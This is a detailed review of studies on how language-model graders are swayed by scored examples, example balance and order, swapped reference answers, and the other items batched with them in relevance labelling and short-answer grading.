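The single 4-point example that prompted Li and colleagues' study also shifted unrelated scores. The researchers give no figures, so it is unclear whether those scores moved toward 4 or whether they became less accurate.

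Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested scored examples as a way to keep the judge's scale steady from question to question. They used RewardBench 2, a benchmark of 1,753 questions with four responses each, one of them known to be the best. The judge, GPT-5.4, scored each response separately from 1 to 10. It was right only if the best response scored higher than the other three, so a tie for first place counted as an error.

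For each question, the researchers picked another question at random, had the judge score one of its responses, and put that question, response and score into the prompt as a "previously evaluated example". They tried a good response (high), a poor one (low), one of each (both), and one from a different category of question (cross-category). In the first three variants, the examples came from the same category as the question being graded, such as mathematics or safety.

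| Example in the prompt | Accuracy, one score per response | Gain over no example (points) | Accuracy, mean of eight scores | Gain over no example (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 73.8% | +2.1 | 81.7% | +0.2 |
| Both | 72.8% | +1.1 | 81.5% | 0.0 |
| High | 72.4% | +0.7 | 81.0% | −0.5 |
| Cross-category | 72.4% | +0.7 | 81.7% | +0.2 |
| None | 71.7% | – | 81.5% | – |

With one score per response, every variant beat the no-example baseline of 71.7%, by 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points. The 95% interval around that baseline is ±2.1 points, so most of these gains could be chance. The poor example helped most, and Lail and Markham suggest that judges can more easily tell a response from a known bad one than match it to a good one. The cross-category example did as well as the high example from the same category, so any real gains probably come from general information about the scale.

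With eight scores per response, the example no longer helped. Lail and Markham write that all the variants fell within 0.2 points of the result without an example, but their own table puts the high example half a point below it. Their explanation is that an example mainly reduces random variation, which averaging has already reduced. Adding a one-sentence criterion suited to the category worked better, with 74.7% accuracy for one score and 83.6% for eight. Adding a low example to the criterion gave 82.6%.

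These results don't rule out that the examples shifted the scores. Accuracy here depends only on which of four responses scores highest, and the judge saw the same example while scoring all four, so a drop that affected every score equally would not change accuracy. The examples' scores also came from the judge itself, so if the judge is too generous, the examples would set an equally generous standard.

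Averaging three scores per response instead of using one raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 78.4% with no other change to the prompt. The majority vote over three runs could therefore explain a good part of the better agreement with people that Li and colleagues found when GPT-4o had a reference. Lail and Markham sampled at temperature 1.0, where averaging helps most, but they also gained 4.6 points by averaging eight scores at temperature zero, because the model's outputs still varied.

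### Examples from human markers

In schools and universities, a teacher scores the examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (2025) reports that randomly chosen graded examples made the models tested significantly more accurate on three sets of student answers. The marks followed no rubric and each set had its own scale, so the examples were the models' main evidence of what the marks meant. It would be odd to call their influence a bias.

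*Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) compared prompts containing a rubric, graded submissions, or both in a bioinformatics course. The models were stricter than the teaching assistants with only the rubric, more lenient with only the graded submissions, and closest to the assistants' marks with both. The paper notes that most students' answers resembled one of the graded submissions, which gave the models a pattern to match. That may also explain the leniency, if a model gives credit for resemblance without checking each criterion.

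Scored examples are supposed to shift the grader's scale, but they also bring in accidental features, such as which examples someone chose, what order they appear in, and how many have high scores.

### The balance of good and bad marks

Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, measured how the balance of verdicts in a prompt's examples affects a judge. Their judge, Llama-3.1-8B, answered Yes or No to whether another model's answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers. Its prompt contained four worked examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a model's answer and a verdict. The researchers changed the examples and kept the answers under review fixed. Two people also judged 200 answers from each of two benchmarks, and another language model settled their disagreements.

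| Verdicts in the four examples | Answers accepted, NExT-QA | Answers accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Yes, 3 No | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 Yes, 2 No (first set) | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 Yes, 2 No (second set) | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 Yes, 1 No | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

When three of the four examples were accepted answers, the judge accepted 29.5 percentage points more answers than people did on one benchmark and 19.5 points more on the other. When three were rejected answers, its acceptance rate stayed within 1.5 points of theirs. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that lopsided examples can make a judge too lenient but not too strict, at least within this range.

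The evidence for the inflation looks strong, but its cause is less certain because only one set of examples had a Yes majority, and that set also had a different mix of question types. The researchers argue that the mix can't explain the jump because accuracy differed by only about 9 points between question types. Something else about those four examples could still be responsible, but the other sets of four gave very similar results to one another, which makes it less likely that an arbitrary detail produced a jump this large.

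The claim that the effect runs in only one direction is weaker, because it depends on a single set of examples with a No majority. The proposed explanation is that the judge already leans toward Yes, so examples with a Yes majority strengthen the lean, while examples with a No majority must first overcome it. But with balanced examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did on NExT-QA. The researchers did not record how close the judge was to switching between Yes and No, which would have tested the explanation directly.

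The acceptance rate is a poor guide to the judge's quality because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out. On NExT-QA, the first balanced set of examples led to 40 wrong acceptances and 42 wrong rejections among 200 answers, so the acceptance rate looked nearly perfect despite 82 errors. The set with three accepted examples led to 66 wrong acceptances and 7 wrong rejections, a total of 73. The lopsided examples changed the kind of error far more than the number, and the kind of error is what matters for a benchmark that reports the share of accepted answers.

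A prompt with a single example was much less stable. Over five examples, the share of accepted answers on NExT-QA ranged from 53.06% to 71.20%. One example raised the share by 16.09 points over a prompt with no examples, but the average gain across all five was 5.88 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The model that wrote the answers saw the same examples, so some of the spread may come from changes in the answers. Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the verdicts and averaging over at least four sets of examples.

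### Order and choice

Yoshida (2024), in *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, varied the scored essays in the prompts of several GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. The models tended to favour the score that appeared most often among the examples and the score of the most recent example. Both biases were stronger in GPT-3.5. With well-chosen examples, some versions of GPT-3.5 agreed with human markers better than some versions of GPT-4.

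Kubesch, Huber and Havas (2026), in *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. The model graded a series of example essays, seeing the official grade after each guess, and then graded a new one. Its grades were too harsh when the examples ran from best to worst and too generous when they ran from worst to best. In both cases, it erred toward the last grade it had seen.

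Mixed orders such as 1, 5, 2, 4, 3 did worse on good and bad essays. These sequences ended on a 3, so a pull toward the last example would also produce this result. But a fixed series of three essays, one perfect, one average and one failed, gave stable grades even though it ended on a fail. Kubesch and colleagues give no figures for these order effects, and the comparisons come from test runs on only 101 exam papers.

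They measured how the choice of examples affected agreement with the human grader, using quadratic weighted kappa. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, and it penalises large misses more than small ones. For the final grade, it was 0.29 with no examples, 0.48 with the one graded essay most similar to the new one, and 0.38 with seven similar essays. In the guess-and-correct format, it was 0.25 with five examples covering every grade, which is below the result with no examples, and 0.40 with the series of three.

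Similar essays helped as background material but did harm in the guess-and-correct format, where a run of very good or very bad matches pulled the grades toward those of the most recent examples. A similar essay is likely to be the most informative example, but choosing examples by similarity gives up control over the balance of marks. Search evaluation has the same trade-off. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes work by McKechnie and colleagues, who compared seven ways of choosing examples for a small Llama model that labelled documents as relevant or not. They recommended many examples, all from the same query as the document under review. *LLMs as Assessors* calls this impractical for a large collection of queries, since somebody would have to label documents for every one of them.

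### References that judges disregard

The judges discussed so far all gave a graded text some weight, and sometimes too much. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that on factual questions, judges can give the reference answer too little weight. The study replaced the reference answer with a wrong one and tested whether the judge still graded by it.

For each question, the researchers had the original reference, a swapped reference, and two candidate answers, one written to match each reference. They instructed the judge to mark a candidate correct if it agreed with the reference in the prompt. One question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and a random swap changed the reference from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. The judge should have marked the answer "Bing Russell" correct, but after being told to reason step by step, it called the reference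 wrong and marked the answer incorrect.

The table shows the share of correct verdicts on two of the four question sets, before and after random swaps.

| Judge | SciQ, original | SciQ, swapped | PopQA, original | PopQA, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 99.2% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 98.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 99.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.7% | 97.8% |
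| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

GPT-4o's errors were mostly wrong rejections. On SciQ, a set of science questions, it accepted only 14.0% of the candidates that matched the swapped reference and rejected 85.5% of those that didn't match.

Several results suggest that the judge's own knowledge overrides the reference. The loss of accuracy almost vanished when the new reference was the judge's own mistaken answer, so judges could follow a wrong reference that matched their own answer. Judges did worse when the swapped name belonged to a famous person, and better on questions whose answers change quickly, where a model's memory is probably weaker.

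Prompting helped only partly. On SciQ with random swaps, the gap between GPT-4o's accuracy before and after the swap was 48.7 points. An instruction to rely only on the reference reduced it to 34.1. Worked examples of swapped references barely changed it, at 49.2, and step-by-step reasoning widened it to 66.2. With more plausible wrong references, step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap on all four question sets, from 22.0 to 17.8 points on SciQ.

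Lee and colleagues write that every judge showed a substantial drop in accuracy and that the problem persists in larger models. Size alone didn't help, but in their own data GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than 3 points on every question set, and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost far less than the ordinary one. The problem seems to occur mainly in models that weren't trained in extended reasoning.

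Whether a judge is wrong to trust its memory over the reference depends on why the two disagree. If a benchmark has an updated answer that the model never learned, a judge that trusts its memory will fail correct answers. If the reference contains a mistake, the same behavior protects candidates from being marked against it. Lee and colleagues count only agreement with the reference as correct, which suits their question about following instructions. But their random swaps are often absurd, and a human marker who found Bing Russell in the answer key would probably query it.

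GPT-4o, which was tested in both experiments, changed nearly half of its quality scores when a 5-point reference appeared but rejected most SciQ answers that matched a swapped key. One possible reason is that a model's prior is weak on whether a response deserves a 3 or a 4 but strong on facts, such as Shere Khan being the tiger. If so, marks on factual answers should be harder to move than marks on style. The prior-score experiment does not support this, since scores shifted slightly more for factual answers than for creative ones, but it covered only five tasks of each kind. A test with scored references on both kinds of question would be more informative.

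## Search results scored after strong or weak documents

When a model scores search results in batches, strong or weak documents early in a batch can shift the scores of later ones, even though nobody chose the early ones as references or examples.

Relevance labelling means scoring how well a document answers a search query. A common scale runs from 0, for an irrelevant passage, to 3, for one that answers the query perfectly. Developers use the labels to train ranking algorithms and to compare search systems, since a good system puts passages with high labels near the top. Human labelling is slow and expensive, so many developers now use language models, and scoring several items in one prompt cuts the cost further. *PosIR* (2026), a benchmark for search systems, checked its labels this way, giving DeepSeek-V3.1 one document with a list of questions and asking for a score from 0 to 4 for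 each question.

### Threshold priming in people

Researchers had found order effects in human labelling well before they tested models. In *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration* (Scholer, Kelly and colleagues, 2013), 82 people judged documents for three search topics. Each person first judged a set of highly relevant, moderately relevant or irrelevant documents, and then a closing set that was the same for everyone. People who had started with irrelevant documents gave the closing set higher scores than the others did.

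The researchers call this contrast effect threshold priming, because the early documents seem to set the standard for later ones. Scholer and colleagues recommend showing assessors documents of several relevance levels early on, so that they don't settle on a standard that is too low or too high.

Roegiest and Cormack (2016), in *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, found a similar effect with yes-or-no labels. Their assessors judged the same documents relevant 54% of the time when the surrounding documents came from random or uncertainty sampling, and 42% of the time when they came from relevance sampling, which picks the documents most likely to be relevant.

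### One batch, step by step

In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) adapted Scholer and colleagues' design for language models, apparently for the first time. They took queries, passages and human labels from the 2019 Deep Learning track of TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. They kept the ten queries that had at least 12 passages at each of the four relevance levels.

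One query was "how long is life cycle of flea". Human assessors had given 171 of its passages a 0, 130 a 2 and 22 a 3. A single trial worked like this:

1. The researchers picked four passages at random from those with a true score of 2. These were the target documents.
2. They picked four passages with a true score of 3 and four with a true score of 0.
3. They built two batches of eight, one with the 3s followed by the targets and one with the 0s followed by the same targets.
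4. The judge read each batch in a separate prompt and returned eight scores as a list.
5. The researchers compared the scores of the four targets in the two lists.

Suppose the judge returns 3, 3, 2, 3, 1, 1, 1, 0 for the first batch and 0, 0, 1, 0, 2, 2, 1, 2 for the second. The same four target passages average 0.75 after the strong documents and 1.75 after the weak ones. These scores are invented, but GPT-4's averages over 20 trials with this query were similar, at 0.88 and 1.74.

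The researchers ran 20 trials per query at each of three batch lengths: four opening documents and four targets, four opening documents and eight targets, and eight of each. The judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 (listed as GPT-4o in the paper's tables), LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA2-70B.

### Lower scores after strong documents

The table averages the paper's results over the ten queries. The human label for every target was 2.

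| Judge | Opening documents + targets | Average after strong documents | Average after weak documents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4 + 4 | 1.37 | 1.86 | −0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 + 8 | 1.42 | 1.80 | −0.38 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8 + 8 | 1.30 | 1.86 | −0.56 |
| GPT-4 | 4 + 4 | 1.08 | 1.67 | −0.59 |
| GPT-4 | 4 + 8 | 1.24 | 1.74 | −0.50 |
| GPT-4 | 8 + 8 | 1.29 | 2.06 | −0.77 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4 + 4 | 1.68 | 2.07 | −0.39 |
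| LLaMA2-13B | 4 + 8 | 1.91 | 2.08 | −0.17 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 8 + 8 | 1.97 | 2.10 | −0.13 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 4 + 4 | 1.65 | 2.04 | −0.39 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 4 + 8 | 1.81 | 1.83 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 8 + 8 | 1.75 | 1.70 | +0.05 |

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA2-13B gave lower scores after strong documents than after weak ones at every batch length, with p below 0.001. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the opening documents had no effect. LLaMA2-70B did so only in the shortest batches. In the longest, it gave slightly higher scores after strong documents, with p = 0.049. The paper's abstract claims that the contrast appears regardless of the model or batch length, but the paper's results for LLaMA2-70B contradict this.

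The effect was large for the GPT models. A difference of 0.77 is about a quarter of the scale, and some queries showed a larger one. On the flea query in the longest batches, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.61 after strong documents and 1.84 after weak ones.

Increasing the number of targets from four to eight narrowed the difference for all four judges. The contrast may fade as the judge reads more middling documents, but the published scores are averaged over all the targets, so it is unclear whether the first target's score shifted more than the last's. Increasing the number of opening documents from four to eight widened the difference for the GPT models but not for the LLaMA models.

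The reversal for LLaMA2-70B is weak evidence of assimilation. Its scores were significantly higher after strong documents on five queries, significantly lower on two, and about the same on the other three. If each query counts as one observation, the average difference of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.09, so it could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may have behaved like the human assessors in a 2015 study by Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz, but say this needs more testing. Those assessors tended to score the second document higher when the first was highly relevant.

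The small p-values should also be read with some caution, because the trials reused documents. The query "exons definition biology" had only 15 passages with a true score of 2, but 20 trials with eight targets each need 160, so each passage appeared about 11 times. The results for the GPT models don't depend on these p-values, because in the longest batches both models gave higher average scores after weak documents on all ten queries.

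### The Medicare query

The query "medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation" did not fit the pattern. GPT-3.5 gave the query's targets nearly the same average after strong and weak documents at every batch length. GPT-4 scored them higher after strong documents at the two shorter batch lengths (1.37 against 1.21, and 1.51 against 1.27), but lower at the longest (1.80 against 1.97). The paper's table wrongly marks that last result as another reversal, when the averages show the opposite.

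LLaMA2-70B scored the Medicare targets lower after strong documents than after weak ones, the opposite of its pattern on most queries. In the longest batches, their average score was 1.75 after strong documents and 2.14 after weak ones.

Chen and colleagues don't explain why this query differs. Many of its passages had high labels (65 had a 3), so a shortage of strong documents is not the reason. Perhaps the judges disagreed with the human assessors about which passages were strong. If a judge saw little difference between the 3s and the 0s, there would be no threshold to shift. The judges' scores for the opening documents would help test this, but the paper's results cover only the targets.

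Disagreement with the human labels was sometimes larger than the priming effect. For the query "lps laws definition", GPT-4 gave passages that people had scored 2 an average of 0.16 after strong documents and 0.54 after weak ones in the shortest batches.

### What the design leaves open

The experiment had no neutral condition, such as a batch that opened with a mix of strong and weak documents or a prompt with one document, so it can't show whether strong documents lower the later scores, weak documents raise them, or both. Weak documents may have raised scores even in the longest batches, where GPT-4's average after them was close to the human label of 2. If GPT-4 would have given these passages an average of 1.7 on their own, both openings shifted its scores.

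The cause of the contrast is also uncertain. The prompt contained no scores, so the only earlier scores the judge could see were its own. By the time it scored the first target, it had read every document in the batch and scored each opening document. Strong opening documents presumably received mostly high scores. As in Li and colleagues' experiment with scored references, the texts and the scores changed together, so the design can't separate their effects. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) later changed them separately on other grading tasks and found that both matter.

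Here too, repetition and contrast could have opposite effects. A row of 3s in the output might make another 3 more likely, and a long enough row could cancel the contrast. That would fit LLaMA2-70B's results, but it is a guess.

Repetition is another possible cause. A passage that gives the length of the flea's life cycle is useful on its own, but adds little after four passages that already answered the question. A judge that lowers its score because of the repetition is measuring novelty, which the labels are not supposed to include. Many of Scholer and colleagues' human participants said they also found novelty hard to ignore. Researchers could separate repetition from contrast by putting strong documents for a different query before the targets. If the scores still fell, repetition could not be the reason. More general theories of contrast would also have to explain why the effect varied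 so much with the model and the query.

### The 2025 follow-up

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), four of whom had worked on the first experiment, tested a possible remedy for threshold priming. They instructed the judge in the prompt to imitate a person with a certain personality, such as high openness or low neuroticism. They tested ten personalities and a default with no such instruction.

The judges were GPT-3.5, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, and the queries came from the 2021 and 2022 TREC tracks. The paper gives the number of queries as 39 in one place and 49 elsewhere, and its breakdown of 15 from 2021 and 34 from 2022 adds up to 49.

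The targets had a true score of 1 or 2, and there were four batch lengths, which made eight configurations with ten trials per query in each. For every configuration, the researchers calculated

Δ = |mean score after strong documents − mean score after weak documents|

The researchers must have calculated Δ for the unmodified models, because they compared every personality with them, but they published only how many times out of eight each personality had a smaller Δ than the default. So the follow-up does not show how strong threshold priming was in these models, or whether it occurred at all. Because Δ is an absolute value, it also doesn't show the direction of any shift.

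The counts give little support to the remedy. Across all three judges, the personalities beat the default in 136 of 240 comparisons (57%), while a change with no effect would win about half. The results also differed sharply between judges, with high agreeableness winning all eight comparisons with each Llama model and none with GPT-3.5. High openness, which the abstract lists among the profiles that consistently help, won only two of eight with GPT-3.5. For Llama-3-8B, both high and low neuroticism won most comparisons, so the extra instructions may have mattered more than the personality they described.

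A small Δ would not mean the labels were accurate, because a judge that gave every passage a 1 would have a Δ of zero. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure accuracy.

### Newer models

The models in both experiments are now old, and there is little evidence on newer ones. Xie and Alanwar cite a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that both the order and the choice of the other documents in a prompt changed relevance labels. This suggests the same kind of dependence, but a change in the labels could be contrast, assimilation or neither.

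*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) provides evidence on the direction of the effect, though for research proposals instead of search results. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each accepted or rejected the same 30 proposals in 200 batches, with a new random order each time. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals right after a rejection and 66.6% right after an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9). The other two judges showed a similar pattern.

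Part of that gap would appear even if the judge scored each proposal independently, because every batch contained the same 30 proposals. Suppose a judge always accepts the same 20. Right after one of those, 19 of the other 29 proposals are acceptable, or 65.5%. Right after a rejected one, 20 of 29 are, or 69.0%. This creates a gap of 3.4 points without any contrast effect, and a less consistent judge would produce a smaller one. The interval starts at 3.9, so some real contrast probably remains, but it may be about half as large as the raw figures suggest.

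A simpler scale may not prevent anchoring. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that open models tend to overrate passages, and that they do so less with yes-or-no relevance labels than with graded ones. But the proposal judges gave yes-or-no verdicts, and the previous verdict still seems to have affected the next one. After the first experiment, Chen and colleagues advised having the model label the same documents several times in different random orders, which can be used with any scale.

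## Answers graded together in one prompt or conversation

In the relevance experiments, researchers deliberately put strong or weak documents at the front of a batch, but most real batches contain whatever came next in the queue. Xie and Alanwar measured how much a random batch changes the verdict on each item in it.

One example comes from a collection of students' short answers to science questions. The question asks how an organism's range of tolerance relates to its optimum condition. According to the reference answer, the optimum lies within the range, and the student wrote "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance." The human marker accepted this, and Qwen3-4B, a small open model, gave the verdict CORRECT a probability of 0.97 when it graded the answer alone.

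The researchers then put the same answer into three random batches, each with 24 other answers, and told Qwen3-4B in the prompt that each answer is graded on its own. The model still marked the repeated answer PARTIAL in two batches, with probabilities of 1.00 and 0.85, and CORRECT in the third, with a probability of 1.00. In the first batch, the verdict stayed at PARTIAL when they renamed the items' labels or reworded the instruction.

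### Separability

Xie and Alanwar use the name separability for independence within a batch. They describe an item's context by its slot (its position in the prompt), its membership (which other items share the prompt) and the order of those other items. A judge is separable if every item gets the same score in every context:

Y(i, c) = Y(i, c′) for every item i and any two contexts c and c′

Nothing guarantees this, because, as in the relevance batches, the model writes each verdict after reading all the items and its own earlier verdicts.

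The flip rate between two random batches measures how far a judge is from separability. If an item passes in a share p of all possible batches, its decisions in two random batches differ with probability 2p(1 − p). An item that passes in 80% of batches therefore flips 32% of the time. The flip rate is zero only if each item either always passes or always fails.

The experiment used five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters as judges on three tasks of 2,000 items each. The models rated social-media comments for harm on five levels, marked science answers INCORRECT, PARTIAL or CORRECT, and guessed the star ratings of reviews from their text. A cut-off on each scale turned scores into yes-or-no decisions. Each model graded every item alone and also in batches, with each task's items split at random into batches of 25, three times.

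For comparison, the researchers also renamed the items' labels, reworded the instruction, and ran the same prompts one at a time to measure numerical noise in the hardware. The table compares the flip rate between two random partitions with the largest of these baselines.

| Judge | Harm, new partition | Harm, baseline | Science answers, new partition | Science answers, baseline | Stars, new partition | Stars, baseline |
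|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 4.6% | 12.9% | 4.7% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5% | 6.2% | 11.7% | 4.6% | 3.6% | 1.7% |
| Gemma-4 | 13.0% | 4.4% | 10.7% | 4.2% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Granite | 15.7% | 5.9% | 21.7% | 8.4% | 3.5% | 2.1% |
| GLM-4 | 16.2% | 6.5% | 15.6% | 8.0% | 2.9% | 1.3% |

Dividing the harm and science answers into new batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions, 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than the baselines. Four larger models (14 to 32 billion parameters) changed 6% to 15% of their decisions, 4.2 to 9.1 points above their baselines. The researchers also report earlier tests in which a closed model graded two sets of Chinese comments. Grading in batches of 16 changed 9.2% and 10.7% of its decisions compared with grading each comment alone, while repeating the same batches changed 1.7% and 1.5%.

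Star ratings were much more stable. A new partition changed the written rating of 16% to 21% of reviews, but most of these changes were between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the cut-off, so only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions changed. Before the runs, Xie and Alanwar set a minimum excess over the baselines to test whether the effect was general. Star ratings did not reach that minimum, so the researchers claim a large effect only for judgments with real ambiguity. A judge's confidence gives only partial protection. On the two harder tasks, items a judge was sure about when it graded them alone still flipped 6% to 21% of the time.

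Shrinking the batch helped only partly. On the harder tasks, 9% to 16% of the judge's decisions with five items per prompt differed from those it made when grading each item alone, compared with 12% to 23% with fifty items.

### Why an accuracy check misses it

Developers usually test a batched judge by comparing its scores with human labels, often using AUROC, the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen positive item, such as a harmful comment, above a randomly chosen negative one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Grading in batches changed the five smaller models' AUROC on harm and science answers by between −0.033 and +0.010, and many developers would accept a loss of 0.033.

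Accuracy can stay the same while decisions change because two sets of verdicts can be wrong about different items. If e₁ and e₂ are the error rates in two partitions and e₁₂ is the share of items that both get wrong, then

flip rate = e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂

Suppose each partition produces 30% errors and 23% of items are wrong in both. The two are equally accurate, but 14% of decisions differ.

AUROC also ignores where the scores lie relative to the cut-off. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it graded them one at a time and 31% when it graded them in batches, a difference that would matter to a website that removes flagged comments. Yet Gemma-4's AUROC rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.835.

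### Small shifts, many flips

Xie and Alanwar explain the large number of flips with a simple model. Each decision compares a hidden score with a threshold, and the hidden score is the item's own average plus a shift that depends on the context. Let D be the share of the hidden score's variance that comes from the context. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold is at the median, then

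flip rate = arccos(1 − D) / π ≈ √(2D) / π for small D

A context that contributes 1% of the variance flips 4.5% of decisions, and one that contributes 10% flips 14.4%. Flips grow with the square root of the variance because an item flips only if it is closer to the threshold than the context can push it. The number of such items grows with the typical size of the push, which is the square root of its variance, so cutting the variance to a quarter only halves the flips. AUROC falls roughly in proportion to D, so a small D barely changes it.

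The model simplifies by assuming that the context affects every item equally. But it predicted several patterns that the researchers had not fitted it to, including the flip rate between majority votes over three batches, with an average error of 0.7 points.

### Order, slot and membership

The researchers changed parts of the context in different combinations to find out which part matters. These results are for Qwen3-8B, and the last three rows are averages over the three partitions.

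| Change to the batch | Harm, decisions changed | Science answers, decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Items' labels renamed | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Instruction reworded | 6.2% | 4.6% |
| Same 25 items in a new order | 12.8% | 11.5% |
| Same slot, 24 new neighbours | 13.0% | 10.1% |
| New partition | 14.9% | 12.1% |

Reordering a batch changes an item's position and the order of its neighbours, while dividing the items into new batches also changes which items are graded together. The difference in flip rate between the two measures the effect of batch membership. On harm, it is 2.1 points out of 14.9, or about 14% of the flips.

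The share is larger for the hidden scores. Flips grow roughly with the square root of the variance, so the ratio of the variances is about (12.8 / 14.9)² = 0.74, which leaves about a quarter of the variance for membership. Across the five models and two tasks, the order of the neighbours accounted for 0.42 to 0.69 of the variance between partitions, the slot for 0.09 to 0.32, and membership for 0.01 to 0.25. When a follow-up had every batch graded in nine orders, the range for membership was more precise, at 0.11 to 0.22.

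Xie and Alanwar had chosen a different measure of membership before the runs, and it gave a higher range, 0.22 to 0.44. They found that it gave too much weight to the first slot, where items are unusually stable. When they kept an item in its slot and reordered the others, 4.0% of decisions changed in the first slot and about 10% to 12% in the other slots they tested. The first slot is also the only one where the judge has not already written other verdicts.

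### What voting leaves behind

A common remedy is to grade a batch in several orders and take the majority verdict, much as Chen and colleagues advised for relevance labels. This averages out the effects of order and slot, but not the effect of the other items in the batch, which stay the same in every round. Suppose the student's answer gets PARTIAL in 70% of the orders of one batch and CORRECT in 70% of the orders of another. Adding votes makes each majority more stable, but it will still be PARTIAL in the first batch and CORRECT in the second. Shuffling items between batches before each vote would avoid this.

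In the experiment, majority votes over three orders left 71% to 76% of the flips between two partitions. Votes over nine orders left 52% to 60% but required nine times as much grading as a single order. Membership explains only part of the remaining flips. Under the threshold model, nine votes would leave 42% to 45% even if membership had no effect, because averaging reduces flips slowly and a vote discards how close each score was to the threshold.

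The researchers also took majority votes over 15 independent random partitions, which also average out the effect of which items share a batch. The majority vote still differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8.4% to 17.8% of cases, compared with 10.9% to 19.8% for a single batch. So batching adds noise and also systematically shifts the verdicts on some items. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority vote agreed with the human label on more than half of the items where the two verdicts differed, so the verdict on the item alone is not necessarily the better one.

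Grading each item in its own prompt guarantees that the judge is separable, and it can cost less than voting over several orders of a batch. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored, a feature called prompt caching. If the shared instructions have S tokens, each item has L, and stored tokens cost a fraction c of the normal price, grading one item alone costs the same as cS + L tokens at the normal price. Grading it in a batch of k items without caching costs S/k + L. With S = 5,000, L = 200, c = 0.1 and k = 25, an item costs 700 tokens alone and 400 in the batch. Without caching, it would cost 5,200 alone. A vote over nine orders of the batch would cost 3,600 per item, or 1,980 with caching. These figures ignore output tokens, and caching requires the shared instructions to come before the item.

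### Neighbours' texts and earlier verdicts

Xie and Alanwar call the influence of the other items' texts the text channel and the influence of the model's own earlier verdicts the verdict channel. To separate them, they stopped the model just before it wrote its verdict on a target item, replaced either the earlier verdicts or the other items' texts with those from another batch, and read the model's probabilities for the next digit. They tested 200 targets per task, placing each in both the 13th and the last slot of a batch of 25.

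On harm and science answers, replacing only the verdicts changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing only the texts changed 9% to 26%. Replacing both changed 9% to 22%, which is less than the sum of the two separate effects in every case. The two effects therefore overlap, or the model reacts to the mismatch between one batch's texts and another's verdicts. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those the model had given the same neighbouring answers when grading each one alone changed only 2% to 12% of decisions.

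### Toward the neighbours or away from them

These figures count changed decisions but don't give the direction of change, and Xie and Alanwar don't discuss assimilation or contrast. Their most extreme edits allow an indirect check of the direction. One sets every earlier verdict to the lowest level. If the judge moved toward those verdicts, only positive decisions could change, so the share that changed could not exceed the share that was originally positive. If it moved away, the limit would be the share that was originally negative. Setting every earlier verdict to the highest level reverses these limits.

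| Judge and task | Positive in batches | Changed when earlier verdicts were all lowest | Negative in batches | Changed when earlier verdicts were all highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, harm | 60% | 62% | 40% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B, science answers | 34% | 31% | 66% | 38% |
| Gemma-4, harm | 31% | 25% | 69% | 54% |
| Gemma-4, science answers | 48% | 24% | 52% | 14% |
| Granite, harm | 43% | 32% | 57% | 50% |
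| Granite, science answers | 59% | 60% | 41% | 20% |
| GLM-4, harm | 48% | 53% | 52% | 40% |
| GLM-4, science answers | 41% | 44% | 59% | 53% |

In most cases, a row of lowest verdicts changed about as many decisions as were positive, which fits assimilation. For Granite on science answers, 60% of decisions changed, while contrast could have changed at most 41%. The share changed can slightly exceed the positive share, as with 62% against 60%, because the edits used 200 targets and the positive shares come from all 2,000 items. The results for the highest verdicts also fit assimilation, but less closely.

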